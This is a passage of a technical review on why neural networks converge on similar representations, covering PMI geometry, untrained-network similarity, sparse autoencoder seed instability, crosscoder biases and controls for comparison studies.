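Suppose that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. March and May then have the same entry as October and December. In the table for all twelve months, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, and the principal components of any such table are sines and cosines. For month number t, the two largest are proportional to

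cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12)

and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Smaller components go through two or more cycles a year and add ripples. If M falls by a factor of e for every three months of separation, the first pair of components has about three times the variance of the second.

Karkada and colleagues predict that representations of years form an open curve, because years do not repeat in a cycle, and that representations of places form a curved sheet. These shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, text embedding models and large language models. Because these models differ in design and training, the researchers suggest that the geometry depends little on the task or the architecture.

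The shapes also persist when some of the data is removed. The researchers deleted every entry for a pair of months from a table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order, leaving aside the ambiguous word "May". Other words supplied the missing information, as "ski", for example, occurs more often with December than with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words, which have no season, did not restore it. The components that represent the season grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries, so its effect shrinks as the vocabulary grows. Two models could therefore learn the same circle from different texts, as long as both texts reflect the seasons.

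*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, a 2026 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questions whether PMI explains similar representations in general. A PMI table may cover billions of items, while representations have at most a few thousand dimensions. Dot products could match the table only if a few thousand components captured most of it, and the paper reports no known evidence that they do. Karkada and colleagues offer a partial answer, in which a hidden variable such as the time of year affects many words at once and so produces a few large components. However, their proofs cover only models with one vector per word, and their theory does not explain how the vector for "May" changes with context in a language model.

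### Signal, bias and noise

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes a broader account, in which the common part of two representations comes from the properties of the input itself. It writes a model's representation of input X as

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes X has, such as being a bridge or a tourist attraction. M(X) lists how strongly the model represents each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A is the model's dictionary of feature directions, and η is noise. Only Z(X), which the paper calls the signal, is the same for every model. The strengths and the dictionary vary with the architecture, the training data and the objective, differences the paper calls bias.

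If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the dot product of two representations depends mainly on how many attributes the inputs share. Inputs that share many attributes are therefore neighbours in every good model, but the exact distances depend on how strongly each model represents each attribute. This would explain why Gröger and colleagues found agreement on neighbours but not on distances.

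The researchers tested the account on 30 representations from 24 language, image and image-text models. They trained an SAE with 16,384 entries on each representation, then measured how much each input's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between representations. The overlap was usually higher for the sparse codes than for the original vectors, especially when an image model was paired with a text model. Image models trained by masked reconstruction had original vectors unusually unlike those of other models, but their sparse codes were much more similar to those of other models. Masked reconstruction may therefore affect the strengths of features more than which features are present. The researchers also matched SAE features one to one and found far higher correlations than when they shuffled the inputs. This comparison rules out chance, but it does not show how close the overlap comes to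 the seed baseline.

The noise term implies that models should represent common words more accurately, and therefore more similarly, than rare ones, because the error of an estimate from n independent samples usually falls in proportion to 1/√n. A word a hundred times rarer than another should have ten times the noise. The researchers sorted common English words by their frequency in a public word list and compared six language models with six text embedding models on 500 words at a time. Neighbour overlap was higher for more common words, and it fell roughly in a straight line as 1/√frequency rose. The trend persisted when the researchers used only words that every model treats as a single token, and when they used only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives.

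A regression over all 435 pairs of representations supported the same conclusion. Agreement was higher when even the model with less training data in a pair had been trained on a lot of text or images. However, the regression's only variable for the objective was whether a pair combined two text representations, two image representations or one of each, so it could not distinguish the effect of the objective from that of the type of input.

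The word-frequency result is good evidence that the amount of data affects similarity. It is not evidence against the shared objective as an explanation, because frequency acts partly through the loss. A word that occurs a hundred times as often contributes a hundred times as many terms to the next-token loss, so the network trains on more examples of it, and representing it well reduces the total loss more.

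### Learning from similar data

Two developers rarely use exactly the same text, so the data explanation also needs a reason why similar data should be enough to produce similar representations. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies this question mathematically using transducers. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities, and it can stand for a network's internal model of its environment. Its interface is the set of probabilities of each output sequence given each action sequence. Cifuentes asks whether transducers with similar interfaces must have similar internal structures.

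Ordinary transducers that produce the same outputs need not have the same internal structure. For example, a machine that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on can have two states or, less efficiently, four. In this case, merging states turns the larger machine into the smaller one. But for some interfaces, the possible machines differ so much that no single machine is an approximate simplification of them all, even though their output probabilities are identical.

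The result is better for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose updates are linear maps. The smallest linear transducer for an interface is unique up to an invertible linear map. If an interface has a finite-dimensional linear transducer and a second interface differs from it by at most a small ε, then a linear map takes the second's smallest transducer to the first's with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ is a constant that depends on the first interface.

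Predictive transducers are less stable. Their states hold no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs reveal. Cifuentes constructs a series of interfaces that get ever closer to a target, yet any map between their smallest predictive transducers has an error of at least 1/2. The interfaces differ sharply only after very rare histories, which barely affect the distance between them. The counterexample of Nielsen and colleagues used very unlikely labels in much the same way. The transducers do converge if the interfaces must be close after every possible history, however rare.

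These theorems apply to neural networks only if the networks contain transducers of the right kind, and Cifuentes did not test this experimentally. They also assume that both systems reproduce the probabilities in their data. Training to predict the next output rewards this, but training to sort whole sequences into two classes does not, so the argument depends on the objective as well as the data.

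### Untrained networks

Architecture can make networks' representations similar even before training. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a CKA of 0.99 between networks with random weights, compared with 0.95 between pretrained image networks and versions fine-tuned on similar images.

A single random layer shows how this happens. Let h(x) = Wx, where W has d rows of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The expected dot product of two representations is then

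h(x)·h(x′) = x·x′

In a wide layer, the actual values lie close to this average. Two such layers with unrelated weights therefore both reproduce the similarities among the inputs, and their CKA is close to 1. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a related effect in early layers, where simple features cannot clearly distinguish similar inputs.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that language models were more similar to each other before training than after it. They compared 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from eight families that include Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt for 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Averaged over all 91 pairs of models, linear CKA was 0.864 with random initialisation and 0.612 after training.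 The overlap of the five nearest neighbours also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that shared features of transformers, such as residual streams and normalisation, make the models similar at the start, and that training then makes them less similar.

Their scores for individual layers complicate this conclusion. Trained models had a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, 0.944 in middle layers and 0.917 in deep ones. The last two scores are higher than the untrained average of 0.864. Usama and Chang do not specify in the main text which layers the trained average of 0.612 covers. Training may therefore make the models' representations less similar in some layers and more similar in others. Usama and Chang attribute the score of zero to the models' different token vocabularies. Another possible reason is that all the prompts end with the same token, which would have the same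 embedding for every problem and leave no variation to compare.

They also divided each trained model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The drop appears to contradict the shared-objective view, since the identifiability theorem applies just before the output. But models with different token vocabularies predict different sets of outputs, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, and linear CKA can be low even when an exact linear map exists. The 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.917 for deep layers, which suggests the result depends heavily on how the researchers group the layers.

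Even if untrained networks are very similar, the similarity that remains after training may have a different cause. Suppose two wide networks see photographs of a red car, a red van, a blue car and a blue van, and the input vectors represent colour and vehicle type with equal variance. Before training, the networks have a CKA near 1 on these photographs. If both learn to name the colour and discard the type, their CKA is still 1, but now because both represent only colour. If one learns the colour and the other the type, each discarding the rest, their CKA is 0. The architecture and photographs are the same in both cases, so only the task accounts for the difference. Real networks rarely discard everything they do not need, so their scores would fall somewhere in between.

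Training does not always reduce similarity. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025) followed two separately trained models, one learning to recognise actions and the other to carry them out. Their alignment rose rapidly to a high level early in training, and was higher on examples where the models succeeded. Usama and Chang found the opposite for most kinds of problem, with an average CKA of 0.897 on problems that most models failed and 0.830 on those that most solved. They suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which makes different models process it in a similar, uninformative way. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

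### Similarity within architectural families

A second argument for architecture is that trained models with the same basic design resemble each other more than models with different designs. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared four models on 24 pairs of related or synonymous concepts. Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B process text from left to right, while FLAN-T5-base has an encoder that attends to context on both sides of each word. In middle layers, similarity measured by CKA was between 0.16 and 0.42 among the three left-to-right models, and between 0.013 and 0.11 between each of them and FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, by this measure, architectural family predicts similarity better than the organisation that trained the model or the source of its data.

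The four models are too few to support a general conclusion, and because each comes from a different organisation, the comparison cannot show how much more alike two models from the same organisation would be. FLAN-T5 was also trained differently, first to fill in missing stretches of text and then to follow instructions, so its low similarity to the others could come from its training objective as easily as from its architecture. The result also depends on the measure. Nearest-neighbour overlap ranged from 0.19 to 0.43 within the left-to-right family and from 0.10 to 0.40 between families, so the two ranges largely overlapped.

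Cárdenas Piepereit also compared untrained versions of one pair, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. CKA was far higher between the untrained models than between the trained ones, but neighbour overlap was lower. Usama and Chang found that both measures were higher without training.

| Models | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 language models (Usama and Chang) | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| 14 language models (Usama and Chang) | Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
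| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, middle layers (Cárdenas Piepereit) | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, middle layers (Cárdenas Piepereit) | Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the fall in CKA to a few dimensions with very large activations, which dominate the score more in trained models than in random ones. If so, the low score for trained models barely measures the rest of the representation. The two studies also used different inputs and models, and the second covers only one pair. They do not settle whether trained language models are more similar than untrained ones, but both show that a high CKA between trained models is weak evidence of shared learning unless untrained models score much lower.

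Architecture also affects which features are easy to compute, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks may converge mainly on the easiest ones, which dominate every network's representation whether or not they matter most to its computations. They also raise the more optimistic possibility that few representations can be computed efficiently, satisfy the demands on a system's behaviour or emerge from learning. The constraint from behavioural demands is close to the shared-objective explanation.

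### Interpretable features in random transformers

Untrained networks also complicate the comparison of dictionaries. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

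For each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, a language model read the passages that activated the feature most strongly and wrote an explanation of what the feature represents. It then used this explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature. In many settings, especially in larger models, the explanations worked about as well for random transformers as for trained ones, while those for the control were close to chance. The SAEs' reconstruction accuracy was also often similar for random and trained transformers.

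One possible reason is that random networks preserve sparse structure already in their inputs. Like a linear map between two trained networks, a random matrix changes the dictionary but not the sparse code, and it does so without any training objective. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with a nonlinear step could also make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results for transformers.

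The features also differed in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, which fits a progression from features for single words to more abstract ones. In random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Two trained networks might therefore share a feature for the word "bridge" only because both received that word. A shared feature that responds to many descriptions of bridges, and has no counterpart in untrained copies, would be much better evidence that the networks had learned the same thing.

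The SAE can also be partly random and still score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some of their weights fixed at random values or kept close to them. The best of these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. We therefore cannot conclude from readable explanations alone that an SAE has found the network's own features.

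In artificial data with 3,200 known features of very unequal frequency, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. All four found mainly the most frequent features. The SAE dictionaries of two networks may therefore agree most on common properties of the data partly because SAEs find these more easily, even if the networks also share many rare features.

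### Inputs and the statistics that an objective uses

Since an objective acts only through data, the choice between the two is partly a false one. The dataset determines which inputs the network sees, while the objective determines which statistics of the data affect the best solution. Models trained on the same restaurant reviews can depend on quite different statistics:

| Training method | Statistic that determines the best solution |
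|---|---|
| word2vec | How often two words occur near each other |
| Next-token prediction | The probability of each token, given the tokens before it |
| Masked language modelling | The probability of a hidden token, given the words on both sides |
| Predicting the star rating | The probability of each rating, given the review |

The first three methods reward a model for representing the time of year, because the season affects which words occur together. The fourth does so only if ratings vary with the season. The agreement that Karkada and colleagues found between word embeddings and language models therefore shows that the geometry persists from one word-prediction objective to another, but not that it would persist under an objective that makes no use of the season.

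Networks trained on different inputs can also develop similar representations if the inputs have similar statistics. English and French texts have few words in common, but both mention skiing more often in winter, so models trained on them could represent the months in the same way. The artificial languages of Doshi and colleagues led to similar representations for this reason. In such cases, the similarity depends on structure that the two datasets share and that the objective rewards the networks for learning.

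In the model of signal, bias and noise, strengths and dictionaries can depend on the training objective. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* describes this model as consistent with the finding of Ciernik and colleagues that networks with similar objectives have more similar representations. But the paper's theorem about neighbours assumes that every network represents each attribute of an input with at least a minimum strength. A network that learns to ignore colour violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the cases in which the objective would matter most.

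Huh and colleagues suggest that artificial networks resemble brains because both face similar tasks and similar data. An experiment can separate these two causes by varying the overlap in two networks' data independently of the overlap in their tasks. Similarly, comparing transformers with Mamba, a language model design without attention, can separate out the effect of architecture.

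## How much similarity the measuring tools create or hide

When researchers compare dictionaries of features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they assume that the features belong to the network and not to the SAE. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. On a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. On Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42 per cent. This instability lowers the measured overlap between two different networks, while some other tools raise it, so a raw percentage does not show how many features the networks have in common.

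### Dictionaries that change with the seed

These figures come from Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, under which a feature's encoder and decoder vectors must both match the same partner with cosines of at least 0.7. The cosines formed two fairly distinct groups. In one pair with a cosine of 0.97, both features responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often". In a pair with a cosine of 0.10, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and the other to short strings inside longer words.

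An unmatched feature can still be meaningful. The one for country names had an explanation that scored 0.865 at predicting its activity, well above the average of 0.72. Training more SAEs reveals the missing counterparts only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of features still appeared in only one SAE, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained.

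The seed baseline also varies with the settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active features per input, and rose when they trained for longer. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline with the same networks, SAEs and matching rule as their main comparison, instead of reusing one from another study.

### What an overlap of 25 per cent could mean

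Suppose that the dictionaries of two networks overlap by 25 per cent. If two SAEs trained on the same network overlap by 30 per cent, this is nearly as much as identical networks would produce. If they overlap by 90 per cent, the networks differ in most of their features. In a simple model, an SAE finds each feature of its network with probability b, independently of other SAEs, so b is also the seed baseline. If a fraction s of the features exist in both networks, the expected overlap is sb, and therefore

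s = overlap / seed baseline

This gives 0.25/0.30, or about 83 per cent, in the first case and 0.25/0.90, or about 28 per cent, in the second.

Some real features are harder to find than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. The average rate was about 75 per cent, but many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between. If the whole 30 per cent baseline comes from stable features, an overlap of 25 per cent between networks may mean that they share five-sixths of their stable features. That overlap gives no information about the other 70 per cent of the dictionary.

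Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to account for their being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of automatic explanations of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent, respectively. A comparison limited to stable features would thus leave out many spelling and punctuation patterns but keep most of what affects predictions.

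Unstable features can also hide agreement between SAEs. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features along (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Each set has three perpendicular features that span the whole space, but no feature in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs spanned nearly the same subspace. They conclude that SAEs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. However, this region's effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the whole space's dimension, so sharing it is much weaker agreement than sharing individual features.

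### Sources of instability

Paulo and Belrose found that the older ReLU SAEs, which have a sparsity penalty, were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at a similar level of sparsity. Some earlier studies found more than 90 per cent overlap between seeds on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAE loss has many local minima. TopK is also discontinuous, so a tiny change in the scores can switch one feature off and another on, and they suggest that this makes the problem worse.

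Delisle and Tan identified another reason in massive activations, the very large values that put most of a layer's variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct a vector (10, 0) with one feature pointing along (1, 0) at strength 10. It can also use two features pointing along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions are exact, and the TopK constraint doesn't favour either if there are active features to spare. A penalty on the sum of the strengths favours the first solution, whose sum is 10 rather than 20. Without the penalty, training from different seeds can produce different sets of partly aligned features.

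These unmatched features also appear unusually important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much a language model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Adding a penalty on activation strengths to the TopK loss raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 6 to 95 per cent. Removing the dominant direction before training raised it from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent across the affected models.

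Neither result makes the whole dictionary stable. The features that reconstruct the dominant direction are about 1 per cent of a dictionary, and sharing across all features stayed between 44 and 68 per cent without that direction. Massive activations therefore explain why the top of the importance ranking is so unstable, but not most of the instability elsewhere. Because of them, a researcher who compared only the 50 most important features of each network might still find almost no overlap, even if the networks were identical. Image models may have the same problem, since one direction held 96 per cent of the variance in DINOv2's image patches.

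Training the SAE on more data helps, but good reconstruction does not show that the features are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5 to 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the largest run, but the features were not, as these results for the language model Gemma-2-2B show. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input.

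| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Same partner and both cosines at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples converge to the same features under certain conditions. These include that every best solution of the SAE loss contains the same features, and that training finds a best solution. More data alone doesn't guarantee either condition. The percentages in the table may also overstate the seed baseline. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper gives as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights.

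### Joint dictionaries that favour shared features

A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both networks, can make them look more alike than they are. If feature i has decoder vectors dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ in networks A and B, researchers usually classify it by their relative length:

R = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means the feature is only in network A, a value near 0 means it is only in network B, and a value near 0.5 means both networks share it.

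A crosscoder's loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the two networks, which favours shared features. Suppose only one more feature can be active on some input. A shared feature would reduce the squared error by 3 in each network, and a feature exclusive to A would reduce it by 5 in A. The shared feature would reduce the crosscoder's total error more, by 6, but an SAE trained on A alone would use the exclusive one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) observed this bias in artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 2.5 per cent of them exclusive to each network. Every type of crosscoder they tested learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

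Their *dedicated-feature crosscoder* divides the dictionary into three groups before training, one for each network and one for both. It reconstructs each network's activations using only that network's group and the shared group. In the artificial data, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts in the exclusive groups.

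Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they translated its direction into the other with a separately fitted linear map. They used the feature to steer both models and had a third language model rate how similar the effects were. The dedicated groups contained more features whose effect did not transfer to the other model. In the standard crosscoder, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama typically had a Qwen decoder vector about an eighth as long as the Llama one, so none was clearly exclusive.

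The dedicated design is useful for finding differences but does not measure how common they are, because Jiralerspong and Bricken chose the share of the dictionary reserved for exclusive features, which was 5 per cent in this comparison. Training the same crosscoder on two networks that differ only in random seed would show how many "exclusive" features it produces even when the task and data are the same.

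The length of the decoder vectors is also a weak test of whether two models share a feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared an ordinary five-layer language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Both learned from the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard crosscoder overestimates shared structure. The low cosines don't prove this, because the two models have different axes, but similar lengths don't prove that a feature represents the same property in both models either.

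Chaudhari and colleagues then required a reserved set of features to have the same decoder vector in both models, which assumes that the models' axes correspond. In the resulting crosscoder, 18,940 features (about 82 per cent) were shared, 3,226 were exclusive to the ordinary model and 910 were exclusive to the mixture of experts. "Shared" here means only that R was between 0.3 and 0.7, and some shared features outside the reserved set had decoder vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions in the two models.

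Crosscoders also need their own seed baseline. When Delisle and Tan trained them on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3 to 4 per cent of the 50 most important features recurred with another seed. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised the share to 83 to 93 per cent.

### Alignment that the method enforces

Some methods make different encoders use the same features by design. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) trains a joint dictionary of features on the image model DINO and on CLIP's separate encoders for images and captions. For each input, it adds up each feature's scores from all three encoders, selects the K features with the highest sums, and uses those features for every encoder. Another term in the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing each encoder's representation from another encoder's scores on the selected features.

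To measure alignment, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images that activated a feature most strongly in one encoder and counted their labels, then did the same for another encoder. If label c occurs a_c times in the first set and b_c times in the second, the score is

J = Σ min(a_c, b_c) / Σ max(a_c, b_c)

and runs from 0 for no common labels to 1 for identical counts. SPARC averaged 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a universal SAE, which encodes one randomly chosen network at each training step and reconstructs all of them from that code. Versions of SPARC without one or both of its special components show where the difference comes from:

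| Method | Same active features for every encoder | Loss for reconstructing one encoder from another | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Yes | Yes | 0.80 |
| SPARC variant | Yes | No | 0.73 |
| SPARC variant | No | Yes | 0.26 |
| SPARC variant | No | No | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | No | Yes | 0.22 |

Most of the gain comes from forcing the same features to be active, and this rule also raises the score. If a feature is active on only 60 test images, and they are the same 60 for two encoders, then any two sets of 50 drawn from them share at least 40 images. With one label per image, J must be at least 40/60, or 0.67, however differently the encoders rank the images. The 0.80 is good evidence that one can build a usable joint code for these encoders, but it is not evidence that each encoder would have had the same features in its own dictionary.

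The universal SAE also scored low partly because it fitted this combination of encoders poorly. It explained only 11 per cent of the variance in DINO's representations, while SPARC explained 69 per cent. Dhimoila and colleagues found that universal SAEs scored much better for alignment on three image models, though they used a different measure.

Dhimoila and colleagues separate four properties that researchers often call alignment. Translation between networks and one-to-one concept consistency can each hold for individual inputs or only for the distribution as a whole. Suppose a translation maps every cat photograph to the representation of a dog photograph, and every dog photograph to that of a cat photograph. If cat and dog photographs are equally common, the translated representations could have exactly the right distribution even though each individual translation is wrong.

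Their *Coupled SAE* has a separate encoder and decoder for each network, and its loss includes a term for each of the four properties. They evaluated it and other methods on a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using probes and feature interventions. Human judgements of matching features agreed with the combined alignment score.

| Training method | Translation | Concept consistency |
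|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| SAEs trained for translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| SAEs trained for concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| SAEs trained to match distributions only | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Crosscoder, combined code | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Coupled SAE, 1 in 100 inputs paired | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The two crosscoder rows matter most for judging claims of shared features. A crosscoder adds the outputs of all its encoders to form the code, so one network's input alone can activate a feature. When Dhimoila and colleagues gave each encoder only its own network's representation, concept consistency fell from 0.79 to zero. The zero for separate SAEs is less informative, because their dictionaries could contain the same features in a different order.

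### The same features, packed differently

Scores for whole representations can also hide shared features. In superposition, each neuron helps represent several features, and two networks with the same features may combine them differently. Suppose neurons in one network combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while neurons in the other combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. If the weights are equal and the features are uncorrelated, a neuron's correlation with its best match in the other network is only 0.5. If one network gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes n features equally in each neuron, the correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

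In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested whether superposition hides similarity between networks. They used pairs of small networks that differed only in seed and had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks arranged their common features differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. Replacing the neurons with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raised the matching score considerably in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, but lowered it in those with 8, perhaps because the two seeds had stored few of the same features. Longon and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with random ones to check whether a larger, sparser code raises the score by itself. In networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds, SAE features again matched better than neurons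 in the deeper layers.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived how far packing can lower linear CKA, the score based on pairwise similarities of inputs. Suppose two networks each store the same n uncorrelated features of equal variance in m dimensions, using independent random directions. Their expected linear CKA is then approximately

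m / (m + n)

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the CKA score is about 0.09, even though the networks share every feature. If each network has n features in m dimensions and they share a fraction u of those features, the score is about u·m/(m + n). Two networks with 500 dimensions and the same 10,000 features would score about 0.05, while two with 2,000 dimensions and only half their 10,000 features in common would score about 0.08. Liu and colleagues also found such reversals in simulations, so ranking network pairs by CKA may not give the same order as ranking them by shared features.

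A linear map cannot always remove this difference. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in one network and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) in another. A linear map that matches the first two must send (1, 1) to itself, so it gets the third feature wrong. But if only one feature is active at a time, its direction identifies it exactly in both networks. A poor linear fit, like a low CKA score, therefore does not rule out a shared sparse code.

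Liu and colleagues acknowledge that independent random packing is the worst case. Networks with the same design and training may pack their features in related ways, and if their predictions determine the representation up to a linear map, the packings cannot be independent at that layer. The size of the effect in real networks therefore has to be measured. For the image models DINO and CLIP, Liu and colleagues found higher alignment between SAE features than between the original activations. This agrees with their theory but does not show that packing accounts for all of the difference.

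### Easy features dominate the scores

Some features account for much more of the variance in a network's representations than others, though packing treats them all as equally strong. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to compute two features of each input perfectly, one easy (linear) and one hard (nonlinear). In the layer before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

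Linear CKA gives more weight to features with high variance, which can make networks that compute different things look almost identical. Suppose two networks represent the same easy feature with a variance of 10, and each also represents a hard feature with a variance of 1. If the hard features are unrelated to each other and to the easy one, the linear CKA between the networks is 100/101, or about 0.99. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect in trained networks. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature.

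*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found biases related to a feature's difficulty, and also to how common it was in the data, when the network learned it and where it came in the output sequence. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the easy and hard features but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap arises because a nonlinear feature has several incompatible representations, which spread its variance over more dimensions.

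This bias can make convergence across training objectives look stronger than it is. Two networks trained on different tasks could score highly because both learned the same easy features, while task-specific features add little to the score. SAEs only partly avoid this problem, because their loss also gives more weight to features with more variance.

### Controls for a sound comparison

Changing the SAE's seed measures only the instability of the SAE. A test of the training objective also needs pairs of networks that have the same task but different starting weights, because these networks may learn partly different features. Several other controls separate the networks' own similarity from the effects of the tools:

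- **Matching settings.** The SAEs should have the same type, dictionary size, number of active features and amount of training data in every comparison, and should reconstruct their networks about equally well. The matching rule should also stay the same. A baseline measured by cosine on one network does not apply to an overlap measured by activation correlation across two.
- **Chance and architecture.** Shuffling the pairing of inputs shows how many matches arise by chance. Untrained copies of the networks show how many come from the inputs and the design.
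- **Dominant directions.** Researchers should remove or rescale directions with massive activations, and report overlap separately for common and rare features and for strong and weak ones.
- **Separate encoders.** If a joint dictionary finds a shared feature, each network's encoder should be able to detect it without information from the other. Intervening on the feature should also have a similar effect in both networks.
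- **Subspaces.** Where individual features do not match, a comparison of the subspaces they span can show whether the SAEs have merely divided the same region differently. Random subspaces of the same size provide the baseline.

Suppose that SAEs with different seeds overlap by 40 per cent on one network, by 32 per cent on two networks with the same task but different starting weights, and by 20 per cent on two networks with different tasks but the same data and design. The change of task can then explain only the fall from 32 to 20 per cent. If untrained copies of the networks overlap by 15 per cent, much of the remaining 20 may have little to do with what the networks learned.

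## What happens when the objective is varied and other factors are controlled

### Sixty-four ready-made image models

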